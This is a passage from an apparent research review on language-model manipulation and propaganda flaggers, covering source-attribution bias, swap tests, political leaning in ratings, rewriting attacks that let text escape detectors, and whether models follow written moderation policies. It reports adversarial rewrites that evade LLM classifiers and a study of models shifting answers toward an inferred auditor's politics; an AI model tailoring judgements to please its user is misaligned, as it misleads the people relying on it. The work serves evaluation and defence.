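Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that the cues affect models more than people, but the size of the difference depends on how the effect is calculated. In the human experiment, the Greens' name made a "positive" label 22 points more likely. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers analysed the models' labels in the same way, the figure was 45.6 points. The 13.9-point figure comes from the same labels but averages over all the statements, including many so clear that no party name would change them. The 45.6-point figure describes a typical statement, which, according to the published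 coefficients, the models would call positive about 14% of the time with no name and 60% of the time with the Greens' name. Steadier labels also produce larger effects in this kind of regression, and a majority of ten runs is steadier than one person's answer. The models probably did react more strongly than people, but it would be too precise to say they reacted twice as strongly.

The four models agreed only modestly with one another, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.61, and they agreed least on statements carrying the Freedom Party's name. GPT-4o's agreement with the human coders was 0.68 for statements carrying the Social Democrats' name but 0.37 for those carrying the Freedom Party's. A developer who checked only the average could miss how badly the model did on statements carrying one party's name. Repeating the runs wouldn't reveal the problem either, since the Llama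 models gave almost the same answers every time.

The experiment measured stance, which a party name can help a model judge. One statement in the experiment, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy," is too vague on its own to show much of a stance, but coming from the Freedom Party it probably means stricter rules. A model that uses the name to infer this may be reading the statement correctly. But the party name shouldn't affect whether a model flags loaded language, because "traitors" is equally loaded whichever party uses it.

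### The source-attribution experiment

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, varied the speaker's nationality instead. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 topics, from lockdowns to the war in Ukraine. The same models then rated how much they agreed with each statement under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings. The statement had no source in one condition, and in others it was attributed to "a person", to a person from China, France or the United States, or to a language model.

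When statements had no stated source, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and rater. The models were rating text that they or similar models had written, which makes this high agreement less impressive. When the statements were attributed to a person from China, agreement fell in all four models. It fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, by 6 points across all topics and 24 points on international politics. Grok 2's agreement on international politics fell by 14 points and o3-mini's by less than 3.

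DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a statement supporting universal, publicly funded healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the speaker was American, because the view didn't match the American system.

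Germani and Spitale suggest that the models penalise people for departing from the view associated with their country. That explains the healthcare example, which a simple prejudice against Chinese speakers would not. It also fits the ratings on the war in Gaza, where DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese people. But the examples were hand-picked, and the experiment didn't vary a speaker's expected view separately from nationality. If the explanation is right, a flagger with the same bias would be especially likely to flag dissidents.

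Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, reports a test of this idea that includes much newer models. He collected 2,976 ratings of how strong an argument was, using six short texts on American AI policy, Germany's limit on public borrowing and Swiss nuclear power. These are the average ratings, from 0 to 1, that GPT-6 Sol gave two of the texts when they came from CODEPINK, an anti-war group, or from College Republicans:

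| | CODEPINK | College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National-security argument | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Civil-rights argument | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The national-security argument scored 0.28 lower under CODEPINK's name than under the College Republicans', while the other argument scored almost the same under both. General distrust of CODEPINK would have lowered both arguments' scores, and a weak argument would have scored badly under both names, so neither explains the pattern. It fits a penalty for saying something unexpected, but there was no version without a source, so the College Republicans could instead have received a bonus. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also showed source gaps that depended on the text, while GPT-4o's were small on every pair. Source effects therefore haven't disappeared with newer models, but six texts are too few to show how common they are.

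### The missing test of manipulation flags

These experiments measured stance, agreement and the strength of arguments. There seems to be no published swap test of manipulation or propaganda flags, so nobody knows how often a party name changes a flag.

The closest evidence is from *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026), which varied the person a sentence was about, not the person speaking. Sixteen open models judged about 1,000 sentences per task, each with the names of 984 politicians inserted in turn. One task was to detect misconduct in sentences such as "Financial disclosures revealed that X maintained undisclosed business ties." Another was to identify the intent behind a policy, with labels such as "populism" and "lobbying". The researchers had GPT-5.1 write the sentences so that the right answer was the same for every name.

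On average, right-wing and far-right politicians received less favourable labels than centrists and left-wingers. The far right did particularly badly on intent, the task most like flagging propaganda, but slightly better than others on leadership. However, the scores don't measure how many labels changed. Because the researchers divided each result by the spread across names for the same sentence, a model whose probabilities ranged only from 0.98 to 0.99 could score as badly as one with a range of 0.20 to 0.90. Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge that some differences may reflect knowledge about the politicians more than unfairness.

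AlDahoul and Zaki asked seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, whether 800 claims were true or false. They changed only the poster's job, for example from line cook to accountant. None of the models was more likely to call a claim false when the poster had a lower-status job, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly less likely to. This is reassuring about class, but results for one kind of detail about the speaker don't carry over to another, so it doesn't show how the models would treat a party name.

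The prompt can also change the direction of the effect. Yeste and colleagues had a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, play 791 invented people and react to the Spanish posts. Attaching any leader's name to a post lowered support for it, and the drop was largest overall for Santiago Abascal of the radical-right party VOX. But left-wing characters penalised Abascal most, while right-wing characters penalised Sánchez most. The prompt gave each character a biography and a set of values but never stated their politics. A developer who tells a flagger to read "like an ordinary voter" may be choosing a political side without realising it.

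A developer could test this directly with 200 posts, including plenty of fair but heated ones. Running each post through the model five times with no name, five times with party A's name and five times with party B's would take only 3,000 requests. Comparing the named versions with the unnamed one would show whether one party's name adds flags or the other's removes them, which Loi's design couldn't show.

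### Political leaning in ratings of articles and outlets

A flagger can be politically biased even when it sees no names, because it may associate a topic with a party. *Media Bias Detector* (Wang, Haider and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses GPT models to rate whether news articles lean Democratic or Republican. The paper reports that the models associated topics such as climate and immigration with a party regardless of what the article argued. The tool's definition of political lean may have encouraged this, since it counted an article as leaning towards a party if the article matched that party's "concerns".

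Fine-tuning seems to help with this problem. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026), models without fine-tuning relied on superficial cues in election coverage that did not affect the human labels. Training on those labels reduced this reliance but didn't remove it.

A page's topic also causes false alarms in propaganda detection. *SWARM* (2026), a collection of search results about Russian propaganda narratives, tests whether models can tell which pages support a narrative. The models tended to count pages as supportive just because they covered the narrative's subject. This was common for questions such as whether Western media censor important information, which a page can discuss factually without taking Russia's side.

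Other errors pull ratings towards the centre. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to label 12,000 news articles, a third each from the left, centre and right. Answering "centre" every time would have been right 33% of the time, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 48% of the time. All the commercial models used "centre" too often. Most of them also agreed well with one another, so agreement between models is again weak evidence that their labels are correct. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) similarly found that all the models tested shifted strong political stances towards neutral. A flagger with this bias might look balanced because it missed manipulation on both sides.

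Models can also agree about which source is more biased but disagree about how much to flag. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), all four model judges found more bias in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok, than in Wikipedia. Claude, for example, called 35% of the Wikipedia articles neutral and 15% of the Grokipedia ones. But the judges differed widely in how often they called articles neutral, so the number of warnings a reader saw would depend heavily on the judge.

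Differences between models are impossible to interpret if the labels are undefined. In *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini and DeepSeek to label articles from the BBC and the Guardian "Left", "Right" or "Centre", without defining these terms. DeepSeek consistently leaned towards "Left", while Gemini stayed closer to "Centre". DeepSeek may have been biased, or it may have had a different idea of where the centre is.

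Models' ratings of whole outlets closely match those of experts. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, compared three open models' ratings of 47 American and German outlets with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, the website whose ratings also determined which outlets supplied the Propaganda Techniques Corpus. For American outlets, the models' credibility ratings correlated with these experts' ratings at 0.80 or higher, with Democrats' opinions at between 0.36 and 0.44, and with Republicans' opinions at zero or below.

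This apparent left-wing bias may arise because the models are close to the experts, whose own ratings matched Democrats' opinions (0.72) far better than Republicans' (−0.47, which was not statistically significant). Wenzel Neves and colleagues also found that two of the models sometimes mentioned rating websites in their explanations, so those models may have been recalling published ratings. Whether readers call the result accurate or biased will depend on whether they trust the experts, and the correlations can't settle that disagreement.

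An outlet's reputation can also affect how a model judges an article. Yeste and colleagues cite an experiment by Park and Kim (2025) in which adding an outlet's name shifted a model's rating of an unchanged article towards the outlet's known leaning. A balanced piece in a partisan newspaper could therefore get a partisan rating.

The language of the prompt seems to matter less than the choice of model. Elbouanani and colleagues found the same political pattern in English, Chinese and Russian, though it was more than twice as strong in English. Wenzel Neves and colleagues found only small and inconsistent differences between English and German prompts. In *SWARM*, giving models the original text instead of an English translation changed F1 by at most 0.02. These studies cover only a few languages, and a model with a good average in one language could still misjudge a particular phrase.

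Information about the user can have a much larger effect. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models' answers to opinion-poll questions moved 28 to 62 points to the right when the person asking identified as a conservative Republican. The study didn't test flags, but a flagger that knows its user's politics still needs a second swap test that changes the user and keeps the speaker the same.

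### When the source is legitimate evidence

Some people would argue that a flagger should consider the source, since the text alone rarely reveals a deliberate campaign. If 300 new accounts post the same complaint about a mayor within an hour, that is good evidence of a campaign, even if the complaint would be unremarkable from one resident.

Loi defends considering the source, arguing that ignoring it is itself a policy that needs a justification, because people often can't check a claim directly and have to rely on whoever makes it. Someone who argues against their own interests may also deserve more trust. For example, an environmental group that acknowledges the benefits of nuclear power risks annoying its supporters, which gives readers some reason to take the acknowledgment seriously. Loi adds that people can exploit this by making a small concession to seem honest.

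A speaker's record can be useful in the same way. All seven commercial models in AlDahoul and Zaki's test were more likely to doubt a claim if the poster had two earlier posts rated false. For the six that gave ratings from 0 to 100, the increase was 1.3 to 7 points. This seems reasonable, because people who have posted falsehoods are probably more likely to do so again.

An account's record could greatly affect how likely a flag on its posts is to be correct. In the earlier base-rate example, a flagger with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate was right in only about 30% of its flags when 5% of the text was manipulative. For an account whose posts are manipulative 30% of the time, about 77% of its flags would be right. Ignoring the record would mean treating flags on the two kinds of account as equally reliable.

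The same calculation is much harder to defend when the source cue is a political party. An account's bad record comes from its own posts, but a flagger that assumes 30% of posts from one party's supporters are manipulative will apply extra suspicion to millions of people, most of whom may never have manipulated anyone. Even if the 30% were accurate, honest supporters would be wrongly flagged more often. And if the estimate came from the flagger's own earlier flags, its mistakes would feed back into later judgements.

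Source labels also give limited information about content. In *SWARM*, using a list of known propaganda websites to identify pages that supported Russian narratives gave an F1 of only 0.39. The list missed 251 of these pages, 69% of which were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) added speakers' party affiliations to a fake-news test and concluded that this might not make models much better at judging whether a statement was true.

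Even when source information is relevant, models don't seem to use it by a consistent rule. In an exploratory audit, Loi showed Claude Sonnet 4 arguments about Germany's borrowing limit. An argument for keeping the limit scored 0.65 with no source but 0.60 when it came from a Social Democrat, because the view seemed inconsistent with her party's. An argument for reforming it rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when it came from Christian Lindner, a politician known for fiscal conservatism, because his change of mind seemed to make the case more credible. So an unexpected view lowered the score for one politician and raised it for the other. There may be a good reason for the difference, but the model's responses didn't include one. Loi presented the sources one after another in a single conversation, so earlier ratings may have influenced later ones.

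Loi proposes separating three questions that the models conflate: whether the source really made the argument, how trustworthy the source is, and how good the argument is. A suspicious attribution may be a reason to doubt that a politician made an argument, but it doesn't make the argument worse.

### When to hide the source

Hiding the source should improve a judgement when the text contains everything needed to apply the definition, because a party name can then only make the model less accurate. For example, whether "vermin" is name calling doesn't depend on the speaker's party, and neither does whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

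Hiding the speaker's identity removes needed context when the definition of manipulation depends on intent, coordination or a concealed interest. "This is the best pram I've ever used" is an ordinary review from a parent but a deceptive one from the manufacturer's marketing department. Similarly, a model can't assess "I have never taken money from the oil industry" without knowing who "I" is.

Removing every name from a text, including the names of people the author cites, would make it impossible to judge an appeal to authority. Yeste and colleagues replaced the names of the three leaders and their parties but kept other politicians' names, because many posts about corruption would have had little content left without them. Even with the author's name removed, a post can still reveal who wrote it, as the posts speaking for the government do.

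A flagger could judge the text twice to get the benefits of both hiding and showing the source. On the first pass, it sees no source and labels the techniques. On the second, it sees specific facts about the source's conduct, such as coordinated posting or undisclosed payment, and judges whether the text is part of a propaganda campaign. The tool keeps both answers so a reader can see what the source information changed. Nobody seems to have tested this procedure on manipulation flags. A developer could test the second pass by giving party A's accounts and party B's accounts identical conduct records. If the flags still differed, the party name itself would be affecting them.

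### Why flag rates can't settle the question

Complaints about bias often start from a difference in flag rates. AlDahoul and Zaki cite an observational study in which AI assistants on social media rated posts by Republicans as less accurate. The assistants may have been biased, the Republican posts they checked may have been less accurate, or both. A difference in flag rates is ambiguous in the same way, because one party may use manipulative techniques more than the other.

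Suppose parties A and B each publish 1,000 posts, and 200 of A's and 50 of B's are manipulative. For both parties, the first flagger below catches 80% of the manipulative posts and wrongly flags 4% of the others. The second flagger has different error rates for the two parties.

| | Correct flags | False alarms | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flagger, party A | 160 | 32 | 192 |
| First flagger, party B | 40 | 38 | 78 |
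| Second flagger, party A | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Second flagger, party B | 40 | 80 | 120 |

The first flagger marks more than twice as many posts from party A as from party B, even though it is equally accurate for both. The second marks the same number from each party, so it would pass a simple check that compares those counts. But it misses half of party A's manipulative posts, compared with a fifth of party B's. It also wrongly flags 8.4% of party B's honest posts and 2.5% of party A's.

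Even the first flagger has unequal precision. About 83% of its flags on party A's posts are right, compared with 51% on party B's, because manipulation is rarer in party B's posts. When the base rates differ, an imperfect flagger can't have the same recall, false positive rate and precision for both parties all at once, so a developer has to decide which matters most to equalize. For automatic removal, the false positive rate seems the best choice, since it measures the risk to people who did nothing wrong.

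A swap test avoids the problem of different base rates because the words stay the same. But it can miss a bias in how the flagger classifies those words. A flagger that treated one party's favourite slogan as loaded language and the other's as plain speech, no matter who said it, would still pass the test perfectly.

A tester can check for this kind of bias by switching the political side named in a text, for example by replacing "Republicans" with "Democrats" in "Republicans want to destroy this country." Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models' own writing in a similar way in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They asked models for the same kind of text about paired subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, and had another model compare the two answers using a list of 38 manipulation techniques. Most current models' answers were far from symmetrical. But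 the paired subjects aren't exact equivalents, since the facts about socialism and capitalism differ, and the judging model could have its own political bias.

Evaluators therefore still need to check error rates on real posts from each side, using reference labels from people with different politics. The Propaganda Techniques Corpus team found that members of the public often missed propaganda they agreed with. If all the annotators supported one party, a flagger that missed the same propaganda they did would appear to treat both parties equally.

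## Testing whether rewritten text escapes the flag

A flagger classifies a message by its wording, but rewording the message may not change its effect on readers. A false rumour told calmly may frighten people as much as one full of insults and capital letters. A flagger that does well on ordinary text may therefore fail once writers have a reason to evade it, and language models have made rewriting almost effortless.

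Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested whether paraphrasing weakens a campaign. They had ChatGPT reword copied-and-pasted posts from two American disinformation campaigns, one about election fraud and one about COVID-19. Among 1,200 participants, the paraphrases and the identical copies differed little in persuasive effect. But neither version significantly raised belief in the false claims overall, so paraphrasing had little effect to weaken. *Generative propaganda* describes a propaganda site with ties to Russia that published more disinformation after it began using AI tools. In a survey experiment, its articles were as persuasive as before.

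*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that persuasion doesn't depend on charged wording. In 18,978 text conversations, AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters did. The AI systems used less emphatic language than people, so it didn't explain their advantage. The number of checkable factual claims, accurate or not, predicted persuasion much better. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and its advantage over specially coached debaters disappeared. Persuasion isn't always manipulation, but text that overwhelms a reader with calmly worded false claims may contain very little for a flagger to highlight.

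### What rewriting does to the flags

Studies of propaganda and credibility classifiers, including *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024), have found that rewriting a text can change how it is classified while preserving its meaning.

Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of prompted flaggers in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*. They started with news passages, diplomats' tweets and Reddit arguments that people had labelled persuasive. Four language models produced new versions of each text, and the same four models then judged whether texts were persuasive. The table compares F1 on the English versions with F1 on the human originals.

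| Version | Average change in F1 |
|---|---|
| Plain paraphrase | −0.7% |
| Rewritten with subtler persuasion | −20.4% |
| Rewritten with stronger persuasion | +5.3% |
| Written freely from a one-sentence summary | +9.8% |

Rewording alone made almost no difference. The models did worse when a rewrite removed the obvious signs of persuasion, and the pattern was the same in five other languages. The subtle versions may have been less persuasive, which could explain the result. Annotators still found persuasion in nearly all of the 400 new texts they checked, but nobody measured the effect on readers. The test also counted fair arguments as persuasive, so it doesn't show how often manipulation would escape detection. All four models were fairly small or are now old, and stronger ones may do better.

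A 20% drop in F1 can mean a larger drop in recall. Suppose a flagger checks 500 persuasive texts and 500 others, catches 400 of the persuasive ones and wrongly flags 100 of the others, for an F1 of 0.80. If rewriting the persuasive texts cuts F1 to 0.64 and the false alarms stay the same, the flagger catches only about 282 of them, so recall falls by about 29% and misses rise from 100 to about 218.

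The flagger's confidence may not reveal this problem. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, asked three small open models whether news articles were real or fake. On one collection, Llama 3 classified 87% of the original articles correctly, and its confidence was within 2 percentage points of its accuracy on average. The most damaging set of rewrites cut its accuracy to 37%, which is worse than guessing. Across all four sets of rewrites, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew to more than 30 points. A platform that sent only low-confidence cases to human reviewers would miss many of these errors.

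In that study, sensational and emotional rewriting did nearly all the damage, while neutral rewriting left the models' calibration almost intact. This result could be falsely reassuring, because the averages combine real and fake articles. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth, 2026) reports the changes for each group separately. Its Llama 3.1 model had caught 267 fake celebrity-news articles, and 128 of them escaped after a neutral rewrite. The rewriting also led the model to accept 78 real articles it had wrongly called fake, and these corrections partly hid the newly missed fakes in the overall score.

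### Account behaviour as a defence

An account's history is harder to rewrite than its posts. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, trained classifiers to distinguish 1,045 bots from 1,387 people on Twitter. One classifier used the text of a post and the profile description, and another used the account's history, such as its age, follower numbers and posting rate. Katyal measured their performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Rewriting every bot post in the test cut the text classifier's AUC from 0.84 to 0.79, while the account-history classifier's stayed at 0.98.

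Rewriting the posts couldn't have changed the account-history score, because none of its inputs came from the posts. But the original score of 0.98 is probably too optimistic for today's platforms. The accounts date from 2017–18, when 46% of the people in the sample and 1% of the bots had a verified badge. Twitter, now X, has since started selling verification, and campaigns can also buy old accounts. The original labellers had judged the accounts by their profiles, so the classifier may partly have learned what made the labellers suspicious.

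The drop to 0.79 is also uncertain because Katyal simulated rewriting with mechanical edits instead of a language model. In a harsher test that replaced the text measurements with values typical of humans, AUC fell to 0.47. Katyal expects rewriting by a real language model to give an AUC between the two.

Account behaviour helps identify coordinated campaigns because they need many accounts to act together. According to *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026), such accounts leave traces such as identical text, matching posting times and repeated promotion of the same links. A single misleading article has no such pattern. Its author may be a well-known columnist with a ten-year-old account, whose history wouldn't show whether the article misleads anyone. Bots can also post accurate flood warnings, so identifying an account as a bot doesn't show that it is manipulative.

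Some signs of coordination also depend on wording. *TeleTwin* (2026) points out that a language model can give every account its own paraphrase or translation, so the posts no longer share text. Software that compares meanings might still link the posts, but researchers are only beginning to test how well it does so. Many campaigns haven't adapted, and *Israel-Hamas War on X* found accounts that still relied on copied text and heavy reposting.

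Behavioural signals cause false alarms too. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that users often behave similarly without coordinating. After an earthquake, for example, thousands of people might share the same donation link within minutes.

### What wording misses without any attack

Some manipulation escapes the flag even though nobody has tried to disguise it. Suppose a mayor announces that burglaries fell by 10% in her first year, but leaves out that they fell by 25% in the neighbouring towns. Her statement is calm and accurate but may still mislead voters about her record. A flagger trained on the list by Da San Martino and colleagues has no label for this kind of omission, because they dropped card stacking.

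Adding the label wouldn't be enough, because language models are bad at detecting what is missing. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave models transcripts of medical consultations and notes summarising them. Each flawed note differed from a correct one by a single error, and the researchers measured how reliably the models scored the flawed note lower. Across eight versions of the test, reliability was 0.79 to 0.94 (0.5 is guessing) when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Rewording the instructions or taking votes didn't solve the problem.

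Detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. But the more sensitive of two such methods caught only 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged about 6% of the complete ones. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the difficulty with omissions may be particular to models.

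Omissions are even harder to detect in news, because no transcript lists everything an article should contain. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses other coverage instead. Its system, OmiGraph, finds articles on similar topics from the preceding days and asks a language model what the target article leaves out and why, such as to summarise or to hide the cause of an event. Adding OmiGraph to misinformation detectors raised F1 by 5.4% on average across an English and a Chinese dataset.

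That gain is useful, but the score measures whether the system identified misinformation, not whether each omission it found was misleading. OmiGraph also can't recover a fact that no other outlet has reported, and it relies on a model's guess about an editor's motives. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) presents a newer method that writes out the missing fact. In a reading aid, this would give the reader something specific to check.

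### Writers and campaigns that adapt

Honest people may also change their wording to avoid flags. Tahmasebi and colleagues' model correctly labeled 633 celebrity-news articles as real. It labeled 299 of them fake after a negative rewrite, but only 81 after a neutral one. Some of the negative rewrites may have contained false claims, because an expert who checked ten from a political collection found altered facts in three. But a journalist whose work went through a similar tool would have a reason to replace "massacre" with "incident", even where "massacre" was accurate.

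This pressure wouldn't affect everyone equally. A ministry's press office already writes in calm, official language, while people who have just lost their homes often don't. A model that flags flat prose less often could therefore favour professional propagandists over the people they harm.

Campaigns can also use flags to discredit opponents. Even an honest speech is likely to trigger several false alarms if it is long, and a rival could publish the most embarrassing ones as neutral findings, which would itself be card stacking. Correct flags can serve the same purpose, since a fair speech may contain flag-waving or an appeal to fear. Comparing the speech's flag rate with the rate for the rival's own speeches would make this tactic easier to spot. There seems to be little research on how often writers or campaigns respond to manipulation flags in these ways.

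### Defences with measured benefits

Training on rewritten text has helped in several related tasks. In *ConspEmoLLM-v2*, Liu, Thompson and colleagues (2025) added calmer and more positive versions of conspiracy tweets to a detector's training data. The new detector caught far more of the rewritten tweets than its predecessor and did at least as well on the originals. More elaborate rewriting may add little. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) found that training a detector of AI-written text on text paraphrased once made it more robust, but a second round of paraphrasing brought only marginal gains.

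Tahmasebi and colleagues' defence, AdSent, converts every article to a neutral tone before classifying it. They compared it with SheepDog, an earlier defence trained to resist imitations of particular publishers' styles. On neutral versions of political news, AdSent's F1 was 87.8 out of 100 and SheepDog's was 83.0. On celebrity news the scores were 78.3 and 39.6, because SheepDog rejected 93% of the real articles. This shows that a defence against one kind of rewriting can fail on another. AdSent also did better on the publisher imitations that SheepDog was built to resist. However, AdSent uses a much larger model, and the researchers didn't compare it with the same model trained on unaltered articles, so the neutral training may not account for all of the improvement.

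This defence suits fake-news detection better than manipulation flagging, because a tool that neutralises an article before checking it will remove the loaded language it is supposed to find. Neutralising the text might still help with labels that depend on the article's reasoning, such as straw man.

### What a robustness report should contain

Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a survey of attacks and defences, call for tests that measure the risk to a whole system under a limited attack budget, instead of a single accuracy score. For a manipulation flagger, a useful report would include:

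- recall and the false positive rate before and after each kind of rewriting, including at least one kind that the developers didn't train on;
- the share of correct flags that disappear after rewriting, and the tool's confidence when it misses them;
- results for harmless text with a changed tone, to show whether honest writers have a reason to flatten their prose;
- human judgements of whether each rewrite kept its meaning and is still manipulative;
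- the number of attempts allowed per text, and the versions of the models used.

People need to check whether each rewrite is still manipulative, because one that isn't should lose its flag. Automatic similarity scores can't replace this check, since Przybyła and colleagues note that such scores matched human judgements poorly in an earlier competition. The number of attempts also matters, because a tool that catches a single rewrite may still miss one when someone tries a hundred. If the tool also uses account behaviour or other coverage, the report should give results with and without each, so readers can see how much protection it adds.

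### How much to publish

Publishing a flagger's definitions lets outsiders look for political bias and lets writers contest a flag, but it also shows propagandists what to avoid. How much this helps them depends on the definition. If "appeal to fear" is defined as using certain frightening words, a propagandist can drop those words and still frighten readers. If it is defined as exaggerating a danger, the propagandist has to stop exaggerating to avoid the flag, which is what the tool's designers would want.

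Keeping the definitions secret offers limited protection. Lists of propaganda techniques have been public since the 1930s, and anyone who can submit unlimited text to a flagger can learn a lot from its answers. Katyal faced a similar choice and published the bot-detection features, reasoning that earlier research had already described them and that buying old accounts was a well-known way to evade them.

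The same reasoning supports publishing a flagger's definitions and error rates. There is a weaker case for publishing its exact thresholds or the texts reserved for future robustness tests, because doing so would help people evade the tool more than it would help readers understand a flag. Independent auditors would still need to see both, since political bias can come from a threshold as well as a definition.

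## Checking which definition the model applies

Publishing a flagger's definition of manipulation helps readers only if the model applies it. Suppose a news site decides that its reading aid should flag appeals to fear only when they exaggerate the danger. Once the site adds this rule to the prompt, the model should stop flagging accurate storm warnings. If it doesn't, it is still applying an earlier definition, and the published one doesn't describe what the tool does.

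### From training labels to written policies

Perspective API, a free online service, is an example of an older kind of classifier. A publisher sends it a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched it in 2017, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026).

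Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. But the model isn't given that definition. It learned from comments that people had labelled under a looser rule, which required a comment only to be rude or likely to make people leave, not both. The learned definition therefore never quite matched the published one. A publisher who wanted a different definition could do little except move the threshold or use another of the service's scores.

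Jigsaw is closing the service on 31 December 2026 and stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas in February, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw's stated reasons are that AI capabilities have evolved, demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen, and its own mission is changing. It is not offering users direct help with moving to a replacement.

Many platforms are turning to general language models that receive the policy as text. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* describes the input as three pieces joined together: an instruction, a policy and the content to check. The model then estimates

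P(violation | instruction, policy, content).

A fixed classifier does not take a policy as input, so a new policy can require new labels or further training, as Mazzoni and Failla point out in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026). With a prompted model, an operator needs only minutes to change what the tool flags.

A single policy revision can affect a lot of content. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, and 10,000 needed a different label after a policy change. They built the collection to study policy changes, so an ordinary revision may affect fewer posts. Their system finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 decided cases and takes a vote among the close matches, instead of putting the policy in a prompt. Moderators change the policy by relabelling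 cases. This avoids depending on how a model interprets a definition, but it brings back some of the labelling work.

### Familiar names and old examples

A correct label doesn't show whether a model used the written definition, because what it learned in training usually leads to the same answer. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the definition and the training in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* by attaching each definition to the wrong name. For instance, if the definition of a rally appeared under the name "march", a model that followed the prompt would label a rally "march".

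They tried this on news reports of American protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos. Depending on the collection, Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave the correct answer under the new definitions in 3% to 13% of cases and the old answer in 21% to 56%. In a smaller test, Llama-3.3-70B followed the new definitions in about a quarter of the protest and violence reports, but in none of the manifesto sentences.

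Fine-tuning on human labels made two small models give the answer that fit the old definitions 5 to 29 percentage points more often. Their use of the new definitions rose reliably in only one of six comparisons, by 2 points. Their accuracy under the original definitions also improved, so an ordinary test would have shown only this improvement.

Worked examples in a prompt can also lead a model to keep applying an old policy. When Mishra and colleagues changed every definition but left the old labels on the examples, Mistral's F1 under the new policy was about 0.02. Relabelling the same examples raised it to between 0.49 and 0.70. An operator who rewrites a definition without relabelling the examples may therefore change the model's output very little.

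Swapping names is a harsh test, since a person told to call a rally a "march" might slip too, and real policy changes rarely look like this. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) also tested neutral names such as "LABEL_1". Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters classified what one political actor did to another. F1 was 0.52 to 0.57 with neutral names and written definitions, but about 0.1 with swapped names. Some of the original names remained elsewhere in the swapped-name prompts, which may have confused the models. The models could apparently use a definition when the category's name didn't suggest something else. An operator with an unusual definition of "propaganda" might therefore get better results by giving the category a neutral name in the prompt and showing readers the familiar word.

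Even the order of the definitions affects the models' answers. Reversing the list in He and colleagues' most detailed prompt changed 21% of the answers, while accuracy stayed at about 62%. The models always gave their most probable answer, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the changes.

### One text, two criteria

A more realistic test keeps the names sensible and changes what the model should look for. In a September 2026 study, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, wrote three criteria for harmful text:

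- wording: the text contains severe, repeated or dominant offensive language;
- intent: the author supports or encourages harm, and isn't just quoting, reporting or criticising it;
- instructions: the text contains usable methods or details for causing harm.

The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" violates the intent criterion but not the instructions criterion, because it contains no method. Llama-3.1-70B flagged it under both.

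The researchers used four existing collections of texts, none of which had separate human labels for each criterion. They had GPT-4.1 rate every text from 0 to 10 on six features, such as procedural detail, and turned the ratings into labels with fixed formulas. Five people then judged 200 of the texts without seeing these labels. Their majority verdict matched the labels 82% of the time for wording, 84% for intent and 98% for instructions.

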